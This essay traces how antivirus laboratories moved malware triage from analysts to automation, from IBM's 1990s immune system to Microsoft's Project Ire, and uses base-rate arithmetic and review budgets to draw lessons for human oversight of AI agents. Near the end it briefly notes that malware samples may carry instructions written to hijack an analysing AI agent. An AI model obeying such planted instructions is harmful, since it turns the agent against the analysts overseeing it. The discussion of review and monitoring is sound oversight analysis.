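# What the history of antivirus triage teaches about human oversight of AI

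## The work of an antivirus laboratory and the kinds of human review

Antivirus software looks for malware, which is software written to harm or exploit the computer it runs on or that computer's user. Staff and machines at the antivirus firm's laboratory collect suspicious files, decide which are malicious, and send out updates that let the software on customers' computers recognise them. Analysts still did this work by hand in the late 1990s, but antivirus firms have since automated most of the decisions. The automation boundary is the line between decisions a machine makes alone and decisions that need a person.

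Companies that deploy AI agents now have to make a similar choice. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or editing files, as well as producing text. It can take more actions in a day than its owner has time to read, so somebody has to choose which ones a person must review before they go ahead.

Neither antivirus work nor AI oversight can expect a perfect detector. Balzarotti's *A short history of Malware Research* recounts Fred Cohen's 1987 proof that nobody can build one for malware. A usable detector has to accept some false positives (harmless cases flagged as harmful) and some false negatives (harmful cases passed as harmless).

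### One file's path through the laboratory

A sample is a file submitted to an antivirus laboratory for a verdict, such as an unfamiliar program that a customer received by email. Besides customers, Doctor Web's *On the frontline* (2021) lists other vendors, the firm's own products, spam traps and honeypots (decoy machines set out to attract attacks) as sources of samples. *A Day in the Life of an Anti-Virus Lab* (Vibert, 2000) reported that customers' files went to the front of the queue. Many of these files were harmless, since users tend to suspect a virus whenever something goes wrong.

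In 1999 an analyst processed about ten new viruses a day by hand, according to *Throwback Thursday* (Martin, 2015). On 18 November 2015 one large security firm received 1,261,882 new files. In *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples*, Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti (2018) ran the 172,612 ordinary Windows programs among them through every stage of a laboratory pipeline. They could not disclose the firm's real pipeline, so they built a plausible one from existing tools. Their results give a fair idea of what each stage can do.

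The laboratory first compares the customer's file with files it already knows. One list holds benign files, which researchers also call goodware. In the 2015 catch, this list produced only 25 matches. Existing malware detections were far more useful. A tool that reconciles the names given by more than fifty antivirus products placed 69% of the programs in known malware families, which are groups of related malicious programs. If the customer's file belongs to one of these families, the investigation can usually stop here.

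When the laboratory has to look inside a program, it often finds that the code has been packed. Malware authors use packers, tools that compress or encrypt a program's code so that it becomes readable only when the program runs. About half of the 2015 programs contained the random-looking data that suggests packing. Bitdefender counts unpacking among the biggest challenges for its human specialists.

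The laboratory next runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and records which files it creates, which settings it changes and which servers it contacts. The sandbox in the 2015 experiment also gave each program a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and about three quarters scored 100. But 32,532 programs were hard to classify because they had no family name and did nothing malicious in the sandbox. Malware can detect a sandbox and hide its malicious behaviour, but Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues estimated that most of these programs, 27,251 of them, were instead corrupted, crashed, lacked a component or were waiting for a user to click something.

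All this evidence can feed a classifier, a program that scores a case and assigns it to a class, such as malicious or benign. Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* describes how a vendor trains one. Engineers give it many files with known verdicts, each described by features such as content statistics or the system functions it uses, and adjust the classifier until its answers fit those verdicts. The 2015 experiment instead grouped programs with similar sandbox reports and gave the unlabelled programs in each group the family name of the labelled ones. At the end, 26,192 programs, about 15%, remained as high-priority cases for people. Deciding which cases a machine can settle, which need a person and in what order is called triage.

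If the customer's file is among those left over from automated analysis, an analyst examines it. In *Mastering 4 Stages of Malware Analysis*, Zeltser has the analyst start with static properties, which are visible without running the file, and watch it run only if it deserves a closer look. Doctor Web allows an experienced analyst up to five minutes for a verdict and up to a week for a full study of a complex threat. Automated systems have already removed the obvious malware by this point, and Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues estimated from samples checked by six analysts that between 63% and 72% of the remaining programs were benign.

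If the analyst finds that the file is malicious, the laboratory needs a signature, a pattern such as a byte sequence that a scanner uses to recognise malware. In the laboratories Vibert described, the signature had to match every test infection the researchers had produced and nothing in a large library of clean files before the vendor could release it to customers.

A file can also go through the whole process without human review. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) prints the log of one such case. The upload finished at 03:53:23. Five seconds later the cloud service had judged the file malicious, generated a signature and sent it back, and a second after that the customer's machine reported the malware removed. Microsoft chose this case for a promotional post, so it shows what the system could do but not its usual speed.

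### Four jobs that "human in the loop" blurs

People often say a system has a "human in the loop" when a person takes some part in its decisions. In an antivirus laboratory, that person could be doing any of four jobs.

The analyst with the customer's file decides a single case. In AI oversight, the counterpart is a person who approves or refuses one command an agent proposes to run.

Another person may write a rule that decides many cases, though the number depends on the rule. Kaspersky's 2019 white paper *Machine Learning and Human Expertise* describes simple records that each match exactly one file, and records built from decision trees (chains of yes-or-no tests on a file's features) that each replace about a thousand simple ones. Machines build the trees, while experts propose features and monitor the result. Experts also write some behavioural rules themselves. With AI, the rule writer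 is whoever sets an agent's policy, such as one that lets it edit files in a project folder without asking but requires it to stop before deleting a database.

Approving a release is a separate job from writing a rule, because a rule can look sound to its writer and still match files the writer never thought of. *Malwarebytes Revamps Definition Updates After False-Positive Misstep* (Lemos, 2013) reports that in April 2013 an over-broad Malwarebytes rule quarantined system files and disrupted thousands of computers. AhnLab's *Safe Deployment Practices* describes signature updates more than four times a day, each after a period of monitoring by a separate threat analysis team. Trend Micro reviews the logic of new patterns, checks them against known operating-system files and installs them on its own machines. It then uses staged release, sending the update out in phases that it can halt if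 something breaks. These checks take time that customers may not have in an outbreak, so Microsoft has offered business customers partly tested "beta" definitions for emergencies. For AI, the same job is deciding whether a new model, or a new version of the software that monitors it, is fit to go to users.

The last kind of review is auditing decisions already made. Users who believe Microsoft's product has misjudged a file can send it in through the company's *Submit a file for malware analysis* page, and Microsoft's researchers examine it. At Kaspersky, senior analysts monitor all detection records, including the machine-made ones. A person auditing an AI agent would read through the actions it took without asking and look for ones it should not have taken.

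A single difficult file can require more than one of these jobs. Vibert describes the Immune System, an automated laboratory that IBM began and Symantec continued. When it could not handle a sample, a researcher fixed that case by hand and then changed the system so that it could handle similar ones. People and machines can also share a job. By 2015, Microsoft's automation wrote signatures, analysed their metrics, and either released each signature or flagged it for a researcher, according to Microsoft's *Windows Defender* (2015) post on machine learning. People therefore had a part in approving only the signatures that the software flagged.

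Vendors' automation figures mostly concern single cases. In a 2019 paper, Kaspersky expects that of 10,000 new malware samples, existing general records will catch 9,900, behaviour monitoring on the customer's machine 65, and automatic comparison in the laboratory 32, leaving three for an analyst. Doctor Web reports that analysts "manually" process 5–7% of up to a million samples a day. The two shares are hard to compare because Kaspersky's count includes malware that its product stops on customers' machines. Even 5% of a million samples, at one minute each, would take over 800 hours a day, so "manually" presumably includes a good deal of machine help.

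Neither figure counts the people who write rules, approve releases or audit. A firm could automate almost all decisions on individual cases and still depend on people for the other three jobs. The useful question is therefore which of the four jobs people kept doing in antivirus work, why, and whether those reasons hold for AI.

### Why rare harm makes review expensive

Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 cases, which could be files or agent actions, and 10 of them are harmful. It catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,990 harmless cases, or about 5,000. Reviewers therefore receive about 5,009 flags, of which 9 (0.18%, or one in 557) are for harmful cases.

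The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Let *b* be the base rate (the share of all cases that are harmful), *d* the share of harmful cases the detector catches, and *f* the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags). Then:

share of flags that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is 0.00001, so *bd* is tiny and the result depends mostly on *f*. Perfect detection would hardly help, because 10 real cases among 5,010 flags is still 0.2%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold leaves 509 flags and raises the real share almost tenfold, to 1.8%. The table continues the series and adds the reviewers' time, using Doctor Web's upper figure of five minutes for a quick verdict.

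| False-positive rate | False alarms | Total flags | Share real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 5,009 | 0.18% | 417 hours |
| 0.05% | 500 | 509 | 1.8% | 42 hours |
| 0.005% | 50 | 59 | 15% | 5 hours |
| 0.0005% | 5 | 14 | 64% | 1.2 hours |

In the top row, finding each real case takes about 46 hours of review. Any laboratory has a review budget, the number of cases it can examine in a given period, and a detector like this one would use up most budgets on false alarms. The detector missed the tenth harmful case, which is among the 994,991 unflagged cases. An auditor who checked 1,000 of those at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

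Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument in 2000 about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a site that produced 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that the person on duty would no longer care about the alarms. He had no experiments on security staff to support this, and drew on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills.

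The base rate of malware also depends on where the detector runs. Malware is common in the files a laboratory receives. At least five antivirus products flagged 77% of the 2015 programs that had been scanned on VirusTotal, a shared scanning service. Customers' computers are full of legitimate software, and Kaspersky warns that even one false positive per million benign files can have serious consequences there. A detector that performs well on laboratory files may therefore produce too many false positives on customers' machines.

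Project Ire, a Microsoft prototype, is an AI agent that takes a file apart and decides on its own whether it is malicious, as Axios' *Microsoft unveils AI agent that can autonomously detect malware* reported in August 2025. It reviews individual files and logs its evidence so that a person can check the verdict. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports results for nearly 4,000 files that no other automated tool at the company could classify and that were due for manual review. Of the files the agent called malicious, 89% were, and its false-positive rate was 4%, but it found only 26% of the malware.

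The formula and the three figures together imply that roughly 55% of the test files were malicious, which is why 89% of the flags could be correct despite a 4% false-positive rate. With Project Ire's error rates, the million cases in the example would produce about 40,000 false alarms, and reviewers would find two or three of the ten harmful cases among them. Newer models may well do better than this 2025 prototype, but the share of their flags that are correct will still depend on the base rate.

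## How work moved from analysts to machines, 1988 to 2026

At the end of the 1980s a new virus appeared about once a week, and experts could spend days analyzing it. By 1999 several hundred new viruses and variants appeared every month. Both figures come from *The Virus Analyst Headache* (1999), an article in the trade journal *Virus Bulletin* by Eugene Kaspersky, co-founder of the Kaspersky firm. The estimate of ten or more new viruses per analyst per day comes from the same article. It assumed a laboratory with about five virus experts, who also had to maintain the scanning software and wanted weekends off.

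Hiring more analysts was difficult. Eugene Kaspersky found few experienced analysts who had never written viruses themselves. He expected inexperienced ones to flag harmless files and miss harmful ones, leaving an expert to fix their mistakes.

Most files took only a glance, because they were variants of something the analyst already knew. But a new one would hold up the rest. Eugene Kaspersky spent about ten hours just putting the scrambled code of a Windows virus called Harrier into a readable order.

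He nevertheless distrusted automation and warned that automatic or semi-automatic analysis could lead to missed infections. His example was a virus that infects both ordinary programs and system drivers. If the analysis overlooks the drivers, the scanner cleans everything else and reports that the computer is free of the virus, which then comes back at the next restart. But he attributed this mistake to a careless analyst, so the example supports thorough analysis more than it supports having people do it. He had also already automated some of the tedious work. When a colleague sent him an archive of about 15,000 new viruses, a computer ran them one by one for roughly a week so that he could test his detection routine.

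### IBM's immune system

In October 1997, IBM researchers presented a design for a computer "immune system" that would find a new virus, work out a cure and deliver it without waiting for an analyst.

They argued that once viruses could spread without waiting for a person to act, the cure could not wait for a person either. A virus of the mid-1990s took months to spread around the world, because it needed people to copy infected disks or run infected programs. Updates took about as long to reach customers, so analysts could keep up. Email was changing this. A recipient could set off a virus hidden in a document just by opening an attachment, and they expected that mail programs would soon open attachments automatically. An outbreak dies out only if defenders remove copies of the virus faster than it makes new ones.

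Later outbreaks supported the premise that malware could spread faster than people could respond. The Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds and spread worldwide within ten minutes, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *In cyberspace, a dark alliance*. A researcher named Savage told the newspaper that no defence with a human in the loop would work at such speeds. Good human teams were much slower. When the Blaster worm appeared in August 2003, analysts at the Finnish firm F-Secure posted a description 36 minutes after one of them noticed it, according to Vanity Fair (2004).

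IBM's system would also have been too late for Slammer. It could produce a cure in minutes, but the researchers expected the cure to take hours to reach large numbers of customers.

The design worked as follows:

1. Software on the customer's computer looks for signs of an unknown virus. One sign is a changed program from which the software can rebuild the original. Most viruses preserve the program they infect so that it still runs, whereas a normal update discards some of the old code.
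2. The computer sends a sample to the company's administrator, who can check it for confidential data or let it go on to IBM automatically.
3. IBM's laboratory compares the sample with its newest signatures, in case another customer has already reported the same virus.
4. If the virus is new, the laboratory runs it among decoy programs, which it opens, copies and executes to tempt the virus into infecting them.
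5. The system compares the infected decoys with clean originals. This isolates the virus and shows which parts stay the same in every copy.
6. From those parts it picks a signature that is unlikely to occur in ordinary programs, and it works out how to remove the virus.
7. It tests the signature and the removal instructions, then sends the update back to the customer.

The laboratory's part of this work usually took under two minutes for a virus in a program file and about five minutes for one in a document. IBM's tests suggested that the resulting signatures caused fewer false positives than the ones that experts chose.

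IBM had automated virus analysis one task at a time. In ESJ's *IBM, Symantec Team Automates Anti-Virus Efforts* (1999), the IBM researcher David Chess recalled that a machine first took over getting a virus to spread. He still worked out by hand which part of each sample was the virus and which bytes to use as the signature, until the machine later did that too.

People were still needed for the cases the system could not finish. In *Automatic immune system for computers and computer networks*, IBM's related patent of August 1995, Arnold, Chess and colleagues call the last step of their method a distress signal. Their example is a virus that looks different in every copy. The system cannot tell whether it has caught one changeable virus or several different ones, so it assumes there are several, makes a signature for each and cleans the computer. If the computer then behaves suspiciously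 again, the signatures have probably missed some copies, so the system alerts the user or an expert and passes on everything it has found. The patent allows the expert to be another program.

Alerting an expert when a cure visibly fails is sensible because the alert doesn't depend on the machine's confidence in the cure. But if the monitoring software never detects a virus, it sends no distress signal and no expert hears about the case.

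By 1999, according to Chess, a typical virus went from arrival to finished update with no human involved. Unusual viruses still went to a person, such as one that spread only on alternate Wednesdays or under one old version of the operating system. He thought the hardest case was a file with no virus in it, because an infected decoy is a clear sign that the system has found something, but there is no equally clear sign that it should stop looking. Customers sent in many such files, including thousands of copies of a standard part of Windows that was rumoured to be a virus.

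IBM brought the finished system to market with Symantec. IBM and Symantec's *IBM AntiVirus* (1998) announced that in May 1998 IBM withdrew its own antivirus product and agreed to license the technology and patents to Symantec. Bussa's *The Future of Fighting Viruses* dates the first commercial product to October 2000. In *Managing Intelligent Tools Across the Corporation*, Symantec promised a response in two to eight hours, which was much slower than IBM's two minutes in the laboratory but faster than manual analysis, which had taken days.

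The commercial version also let customers choose their own part in the process, since it could deliver cures "with or without administrator intervention" (ITWeb, *Symantec launches Norton AntiVirus Corporate Edition 7.5*, 2000). Chess had pointed out that if a sample has to wait until the administrator comes in on Monday and presses a button, everyone gets the cure later. Symantec suggested more automation for sites that nobody monitored full time, while monitored sites might prefer an alert and a human decision. The customers with the fewest people watching would therefore automate the most, which makes more sense if the main danger is delay than if it is a bad update.

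### Mass-produced variants and Auto-Woodpecker

By 2004 the number of new files had become as big a problem as their speed. Péter Ször of Symantec counted more than 700 new Windows variants in the first two weeks of June 2004. Three malware families, Gaobot, Randex and Spybot, had over 1,200 variants each.

Symantec first built another automated system, SARA, in 1995. eWeek's *Sara tells viruses to bug off*, written around the Beagle outbreak of early 2004, reports that SARA handled 95% of the 200,000 suspected viruses that arrived each month. The remaining 10,000 files a month would have occupied about 45 analysts full time at the 1999 rate of ten files per analyst per day. Symantec's analysts presumably had better tools by 2004, but automating 95% of the work still left them with files to examine.

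A year later, on 22 February 2005, Kaspersky staff met to plan a system that would do the analysts' job, according to the company's *Auto-Woodpecker's anniversary!* (2025). The system was named after the firm's analysts, who called themselves woodpeckers because they pecked away at files all day. Five of them had been getting through around 300 samples a week, or about 12 each per working day, hardly more than Eugene Kaspersky's figure from 1999.

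Auto-Woodpecker collected files from websites, email traps and network sensors, unpacked them and ran them in a safe environment. Automated scanners then examined the results, and the system sorted the files and compiled detections for the antivirus databases. The central component was a classifier for distinguishing new threats from variations on known ones. The first version went live within a few months. It made mistakes but improved quickly, and "before long" only 2–5% of suspicious files went to an expert.

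Eugene Kaspersky had warned against automatic analysis only six years earlier, but the malware had since changed. Hobbyists had written much of the older kind, and each new virus could do something unexpected. The newer malware came from criminals who, for example, harvested email addresses from infected computers and sold them to spammers. They made money from volume, so they produced slightly altered copies of existing programs. A machine that compares each file with known ones is well suited to recognizing such copies. Analysts had been spending most of their time on these variants, which were also the files they could most safely leave to machines.

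The 2–5% figure cannot have held for long. Kaspersky counted nearly half a million new malicious programs a day in early 2025, or about 3.5 million a week. If analysts still examined 2–5% of them at the old pace of 60 per person per week, the firm would need between roughly 1,200 and 2,900 analysts for this work. At the share it gave in 2019, three in 10,000, it would need about 18. The two shares count slightly different things, but the conclusion is the same. As volume rises, the firm has to send a smaller share of files to people, because the number a person can examine in a week barely changes.

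### Microsoft's cloud models

Auto-Woodpecker worked in the laboratory on files the firm had already received. Microsoft later automated the decision about whether a customer could open a file.

A signature that matched a single file was no longer enough. Microsoft reported in 2017 that about 96% of the malware files Windows Defender Antivirus blocked appeared only once, on one computer. If an analyst studied such a file and wrote a signature for it alone, the signature would protect nobody else and would come too late for the customer who had the file. The software had to judge files that nobody had seen before, within the time a user would wait.

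Microsoft did this in layers, with fast models first and slower ones for the files that remained unclear:

| Layer | What the models use | Time in Microsoft's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's computer | The file and its simulated behaviour | Typically a few milliseconds |
| Cloud, without the file | A description of the file, plus its reputation | 312 milliseconds |
| Cloud, with the file | The file's full content | 5 seconds after upload |
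| Cloud, after a sandbox run | Content and recorded behaviour | 14 minutes from first sighting |

The first figure comes from later Microsoft documentation. The next two come from the April 2017 ransomware case in which the service produced a signature in five seconds. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The 312 milliseconds covered only the initial assessment that the file was suspicious and that the service needed a copy. Once the service had the copy, a classifier put the chance of malware above 95%.

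In a later outbreak, Microsoft's automated defences worked entirely as planned. At 12:46 a.m. on 3 February 2018, a new version of Emotet, a program that steals banking details, reached a customer in North Carolina. Over the next half hour, the attackers tried to infect more than a thousand other computers. According to Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018), a model built from 20 small decision trees caught the file on the customers' own machines. The cloud service then ran about 30 larger models in parallel, and at least nine classified the file as malware. Other models and rules combined these results into a decision, all in a fraction of a second.

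Bad Rabbit, the ransomware behind the 14 minutes, is more instructive because the fast layers failed. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes what happened. At 11:17 a.m. on 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded what looked like an update for Flash, a browser plug-in. The cloud models flagged it as suspicious, which triggered a request for the file. A few seconds later, a classifier put the probability that it was malware at 81.6%. The service blocked files only at 90% or above, so it let the program run.

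The ransomware hit eight more customers while the sandbox recorded its behavior. A second classifier used that evidence to score the file at 90.7%, just above the threshold for blocking it. The service blocked the file when a tenth customer downloaded it at 11:31.

Microsoft's account of those 14 minutes mentions no analyst. Staff had made the important decision earlier, when they set the threshold at 90% to avoid blocking legitimate programs. A threshold of 80% would have protected the first victim, but the service handles so many files that a lower threshold could also have blocked a lot of harmless software. Microsoft lets organisations choose a stricter setting if they are willing to accept that risk.

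Staff had also decided what the software does when no answer arrives in time. By default, it holds a suspicious file for ten seconds and then lets it run. Administrators can extend the hold to a minute. A longer hold would probably not have helped against Bad Rabbit, since the classifier had already returned a result within seconds and the sandbox evidence took minutes.

### Language models and the files left over

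All these systems left some work for people, and much of it needed reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its machine code. Microsoft's Project Ire, the AI agent from August 2025, is an attempt to automate reverse engineering too.

The agent begins with tools that identify the type of file and the parts worth examining. It then maps the order in which the program's instructions can run. A language model works through the important functions one at a time, calling further tools as needed, and adds each finding to a log of evidence. Before giving a verdict, the agent can use a validator to check its report's claims against that log and against statements from Microsoft's reverse engineers. In one published case, the agent flagged a function as possibly intended to hinder analysis. The validator marked this claim as unsupported, and the team later fixed the underlying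 problem by changing a tool's rules.

Microsoft reports the agent's precision (the share of files it called malicious that were) and recall (the share of all malicious files that it found). On a public collection of Windows drivers, precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.83. On the nearly 4,000 difficult files awaiting manual review, precision was still 0.89, but recall fell to 0.26. These files were newer than the language models' training data, so the models could not have memorised them.

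The second result shows which verdicts a person still has to check. If about 55% of those files were malicious, as the published rates imply, the agent flagged around 650 of the 4,000 and was right about most of them, but roughly 1,600 malicious files were among the other 3,350. A file the agent did not flag was therefore about as likely to be malware as not. Reviewers could have saved time on the flagged files, but they would have had to check all the others without relying on the agent's verdict.

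Microsoft planned to use the prototype inside its Defender organisation, and considered it promising alongside expert review. It also explained that malware classification is hard to automate in this way because no mechanical test can settle whether a verdict is right. Many features of malware, such as protection against reverse engineering, also occur in legitimate software, so someone with expertise has to judge.

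VirusTotal, the shared scanning service, chose to analyze many files briefly rather than a few in depth. It receives more than two million files a day, and even in large operations people had examined the code of fewer than 1% of new files. Its Code Insight tool extracts the most informative parts of a program, and Google's Gemini model then writes a verdict and an explanation in a single pass. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes a one-day trial on 9,981 Apple programs that were new to the service. Code Insight flagged 164 of them, compared with 67 flagged by more than 70 antivirus engines together.

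Manual checks showed that Code Insight was right in several of its disagreements with the antivirus engines. Thirty of the engines' detections were false positives by Microsoft's product, and Microsoft corrected them. Code Insight also found a program that downloads more malware and sends out stolen data. No engine detected it that day, but eleven did ten days later.

But Quintero and colleagues do not give a precision figure for the 164, and many of the files that only Code Insight flagged were things like adware, game cheats and licence-key generators. In one case, the tool correctly described a component of a legitimate programming product as something that stays connected and takes commands, but wrongly labelled it malicious. A person who knew what the product was for could see that it was harmless.

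The trial also shows how a better detector can create more work. A team could check 164 files in a day, but if Code Insight flagged the same proportion of everything VirusTotal receives, it would flag about 33,000 files a day.

*AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026), which advises working analysts, describes two ways to divide the work with an AI agent. In one, the agent makes the plan, runs the tools and interprets the output. In the other, the analyst makes the plan and shares the rest with the agent. In both, the analyst still verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusion. Zeltser also advises hiding earlier reports from the agent, which might otherwise repeat their conclusions instead of reaching its own.

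Some firms that handle alerts and email have gone further. At Elastic, a software company, an automated system triages every alert the security team receives before an analyst opens it. Fixed database queries close the obvious false positives, and AI agents investigate the rest. The company says that an investigation that used to take 30 minutes now takes under three minutes. Sublime Security's *ASA expanded* describes an agent that decides what to do with suspicious emails that used to go to an analyst. It can quarantine or delete a message by itself, and it leaves an explanation that someone can read afterwards. If analysts read the explanations, they are now auditing decisions they used to make. Sublime reports a 99.7% drop in analysts' involvement, which measures the labour saved rather than how often the agent is right.

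### What became of the analysts

In Vice's *Scanning Code for Viruses Is No Longer a Job for Humans*, Kaspersky's Alexey Malanov said that no human looked at 99% of the code the firm analysed. Without machines, Kaspersky would have needed 350,000 people to do the work, and the whole company had 3,300 employees. The people interviewed described analysts' jobs that had changed, although the headline suggests that the analysts had gone.

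At Bitdefender, software sorted files into clusters of similar ones. An analyst examined one or a few files from each cluster and applied the findings to the rest. This let one person cover many more files, but a wrong verdict also applied to the whole cluster. Liviu Arsene of Bitdefender said that people also had to monitor the algorithms' performance and decide when to retrain them. At Symantec, Andrew Gardner thought that once a person had an intuition about malware, it was almost always worth automating. Analysts who work this way keep handing over to software the parts of their job that they have learned to describe.

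IBM's machines were already writing signatures, which are a kind of rule, in the 1990s, well before Microsoft's cloud service took over the decision to let a new file run. This order of events does not fit the idea that people moved from judging files to writing rules. People more often kept choices about the system itself. Microsoft's researchers, for instance, devised some of the features its models use, such as which packer a file's author chose. Staff also set the thresholds and decided how long a customer should wait.

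Some people still examine files. In 2025 Microsoft wrote that its Defender products still "routinely require manual review of software by experts", and that these experts suffered from alert fatigue and burnout. Only a tiny share of files now reaches a person, but when a million or more arrive each day, that share can still fill a working week, and it consists of the files that no automatic stage could classify.

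Analysts' tasks certainly changed, but it is unclear how many analysts moved to new work and how many simply lost their old work. These accounts come mostly from vendors, who have good reason to say that automation freed their experts for more interesting problems, and none gives a count of analysts by task over the years.

Malware authors have adjusted as the work of reading their code has moved from human analysts to AI. Malanov remembered one who hid a polite note in his program, asking the virus analyst to leave it undetected and pointing out that this required no effort. Zeltser now tells analysts to keep their AI agent inside the isolated laboratory, because a sample may contain instructions written to hijack the agent.

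## Choosing which files a human examines

When a laboratory's analysts can open only a tiny share of its files, the best ones to give them depend on what the review is for. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on malware classifiers that retrain over time, separates two reasons for involving a person. An analyst can decide a file that the classifier is likely to get wrong, or label one that would be a useful example for the classifier's next round of training. Deciding a held file protects the customer who has it, while a well-chosen training example can improve the verdicts on thousands of later files.

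### The files that automation left over

Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues automatically filtered one day's 172,612 Windows programs, leaving 26,192 for people to examine. Of these, 16,658 had done little or nothing in the sandbox. Another 4,177 fell into 204 clusters of programs that behaved alike but that the sorting rules could not classify, and 2,754 resembled no other program in the set. The remaining 2,603 were 64-bit programs, which the researchers kept separate because most malware authors still wrote 32-bit programs, so many of the 64-bit ones were probably legitimate.

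The company lent the researchers six malware analysts with two to six years' experience, who did this work alongside their usual jobs. Each analyst received randomly chosen files, along with their antivirus results and sandbox reports. The analyst decided whether each file was malicious, named its type and family if possible, and noted how long this took and whether the reports had been enough. Because the programs in a cluster behaved alike, the researchers took only one to three programs from each cluster.

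Examining a file took between 30 seconds and 90 minutes. From the average, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues estimated that a cursory look at 24,000 files would take 900 hours, or a little over two minutes each. At that rate, the company would need about 112 people working eight-hour days to keep up, and Windows programs were only 14% of what arrived. The researchers expected a few thousand files to need proper reverse engineering afterwards, at an hour or more each, which could take longer in total than the first look at all 24,000.

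Among the high-priority programs that had shown clear behaviour in the sandbox, the analysts reached more than 95% of their verdicts from the existing reports alone. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues suggested that a trained classifier could take over these decisions, as long as uncertain cases still went to experts.

But this figure leaves out the programs that stayed inactive in the sandbox. Their reports contained little information, and about a third of these programs needed extensive manual analysis. If a firm automated the easy verdicts, its analysts would have fewer files, but a much larger share would take a long time to analyze.

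### Why harmless files are the hardest

Benign files were the hardest to analyse, as David Chess had already found at IBM. An analyst can call a file malicious on one clear piece of evidence, such as a program inserting its code into another program, but has to rule out every sign of harm before calling a file benign. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues compare this to the difference between finding a security flaw in a program and proving that it has none.

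Analysts can trust a file that carries a valid digital signature from a known company, or download the same program from the maker's website and check that the two copies are identical. Otherwise, only complete reverse engineering would settle whether the file is malicious, and that takes too long. The analysts examined 101 of the 64-bit programs that no antivirus product had flagged and found nothing malicious in any of them. They still marked 11 for further work because these files carried the name of a well-known product but no signature, so somebody could have added malicious code to them.

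Automatic filters also let harmless files pile up. Most filters check for signs of malice, which benign files don't have. A list of known benign files matches only exact copies, and most legitimate files differ slightly from one machine to the next, so they end up in the same pile as new malware. This is why most of the leftover programs were benign. An analyst who clears one of them has usually looked for a while and found nothing wrong. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues acknowledged that they had no definitive evidence for these verdicts.

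Nobody can examine every file in depth, so the order matters. The researchers gave low priority to programs that closely resembled known malware. Security products already block such programs, so a sophisticated attacker gains nothing by imitating known malware. The researchers gave the highest priority to suspicious programs that belonged to no known family and to those that stayed inactive in the sandbox for no apparent reason.

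Important malware can sit in a collection for a long time if nobody picks it out. *Needles in a haystack* (Graziano, Canali and colleagues, 2015) looked back through files that people had submitted to a public sandbox and found samples of Regin, a spying tool, and of malware from the Equation Group, a highly skilled hacking team. The samples had been submitted months or even years before anyone detected them.

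### Reviewing files to train the detector

*Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) presents a system in which analysts spend their limited time on training examples, and tests it on 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. The system trains a new classifier every week, which requires labeling every program collected so far as malicious or benign.

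The system first checks the results from antivirus products and labels a program malicious if enough of them flag it. It does not assume that an unflagged program is benign, because vendors would rather miss malware than block legitimate software. Among programs that VirusTotal had scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost that many.

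The current classifier then scores the unflagged programs. Any program that scores above a high threshold also gets a malicious label, without review. The system ranks the rest by score and sends reviewers as many of the highest-scoring ones as the review budget allows. It labels everything else benign.

Under a more common rule, uncertainty sampling, reviewers examine the cases whose classification is least certain. Suppose three programs score 1.2, 0.1 and −3, where 0 is the boundary between malicious and benign and 1.25 is the threshold for automatic relabelling. If the budget allows one review, uncertainty sampling selects the program at 0.1 because it is closest to the boundary, whereas Miller and colleagues' rule selects the one at 1.2.

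They chose this rule because their system labels unreviewed programs benign by default. A review therefore corrects a label only when the reviewer finds the program malicious, which is more likely when the program has a high score. Uncertainty sampling makes more sense when reviewers are the only source of labels.

Benign verdicts are still useful for training the classifier. It rates programs near the top of the ranking as malicious, so when a reviewer finds one harmless, the verdict corrects a mistake. One example among a million would barely change the classifier, so the system gives these corrections ten times the normal weight in training.

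With 80 reviews a day and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, uncertainty sampling detected 17 percentage points less malware than the full method. The selection rule accounts for only part of that difference, because the full method also includes the automatic relabelling and the extra weight.

### What a review budget bought

Miller and colleagues also varied the number and accuracy of the reviews. These are the detection rates when the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign programs:

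| Reviews a day | Accuracy of reviewers | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72% |
| 10 | Always right | 77% |
| 80 | Always right | 89% |
| 80 | Catch 90% of malware, wrongly flag 5% of benign programs | 82% |

The first ten daily reviews added five percentage points, or half a point each. The next 70 added 12 points, or about a sixth of a point each. Reviews beyond 80 a day added little. With 80 daily reviews, the system also caught 42% of the malware that no antivirus product had flagged when it first appeared.

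Fairly good reviewers, with the error rates in the last row, gained ten points, compared with 17 for perfect reviewers. Even so, 80 imperfect reviews a day were better than ten perfect ones.

Miller and colleagues simulated the analysts in this experiment. Each review revealed a label based on antivirus scans from at least eight months after the program first appeared, so a reviewer who was "always right" agreed with what antivirus vendors later concluded. To simulate imperfect reviewers, they made some labels wrong at random. Real analysts probably make their mistakes on the same deceptive programs, which could do more damage because the classifier would be trained on a consistent pattern of wrong labels. The training did at least use only antivirus results available at the time, which avoids a common way of inflating such figures.

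The figure of 80 reviews a day also depends on the size of the collection:

- 2.5 years is about 913 days.
- 1,100,000 programs ÷ 913 days ≈ 1,205 programs a day.
- 80 reviews ÷ 1,205 programs ≈ 6.6%, or roughly 7%.

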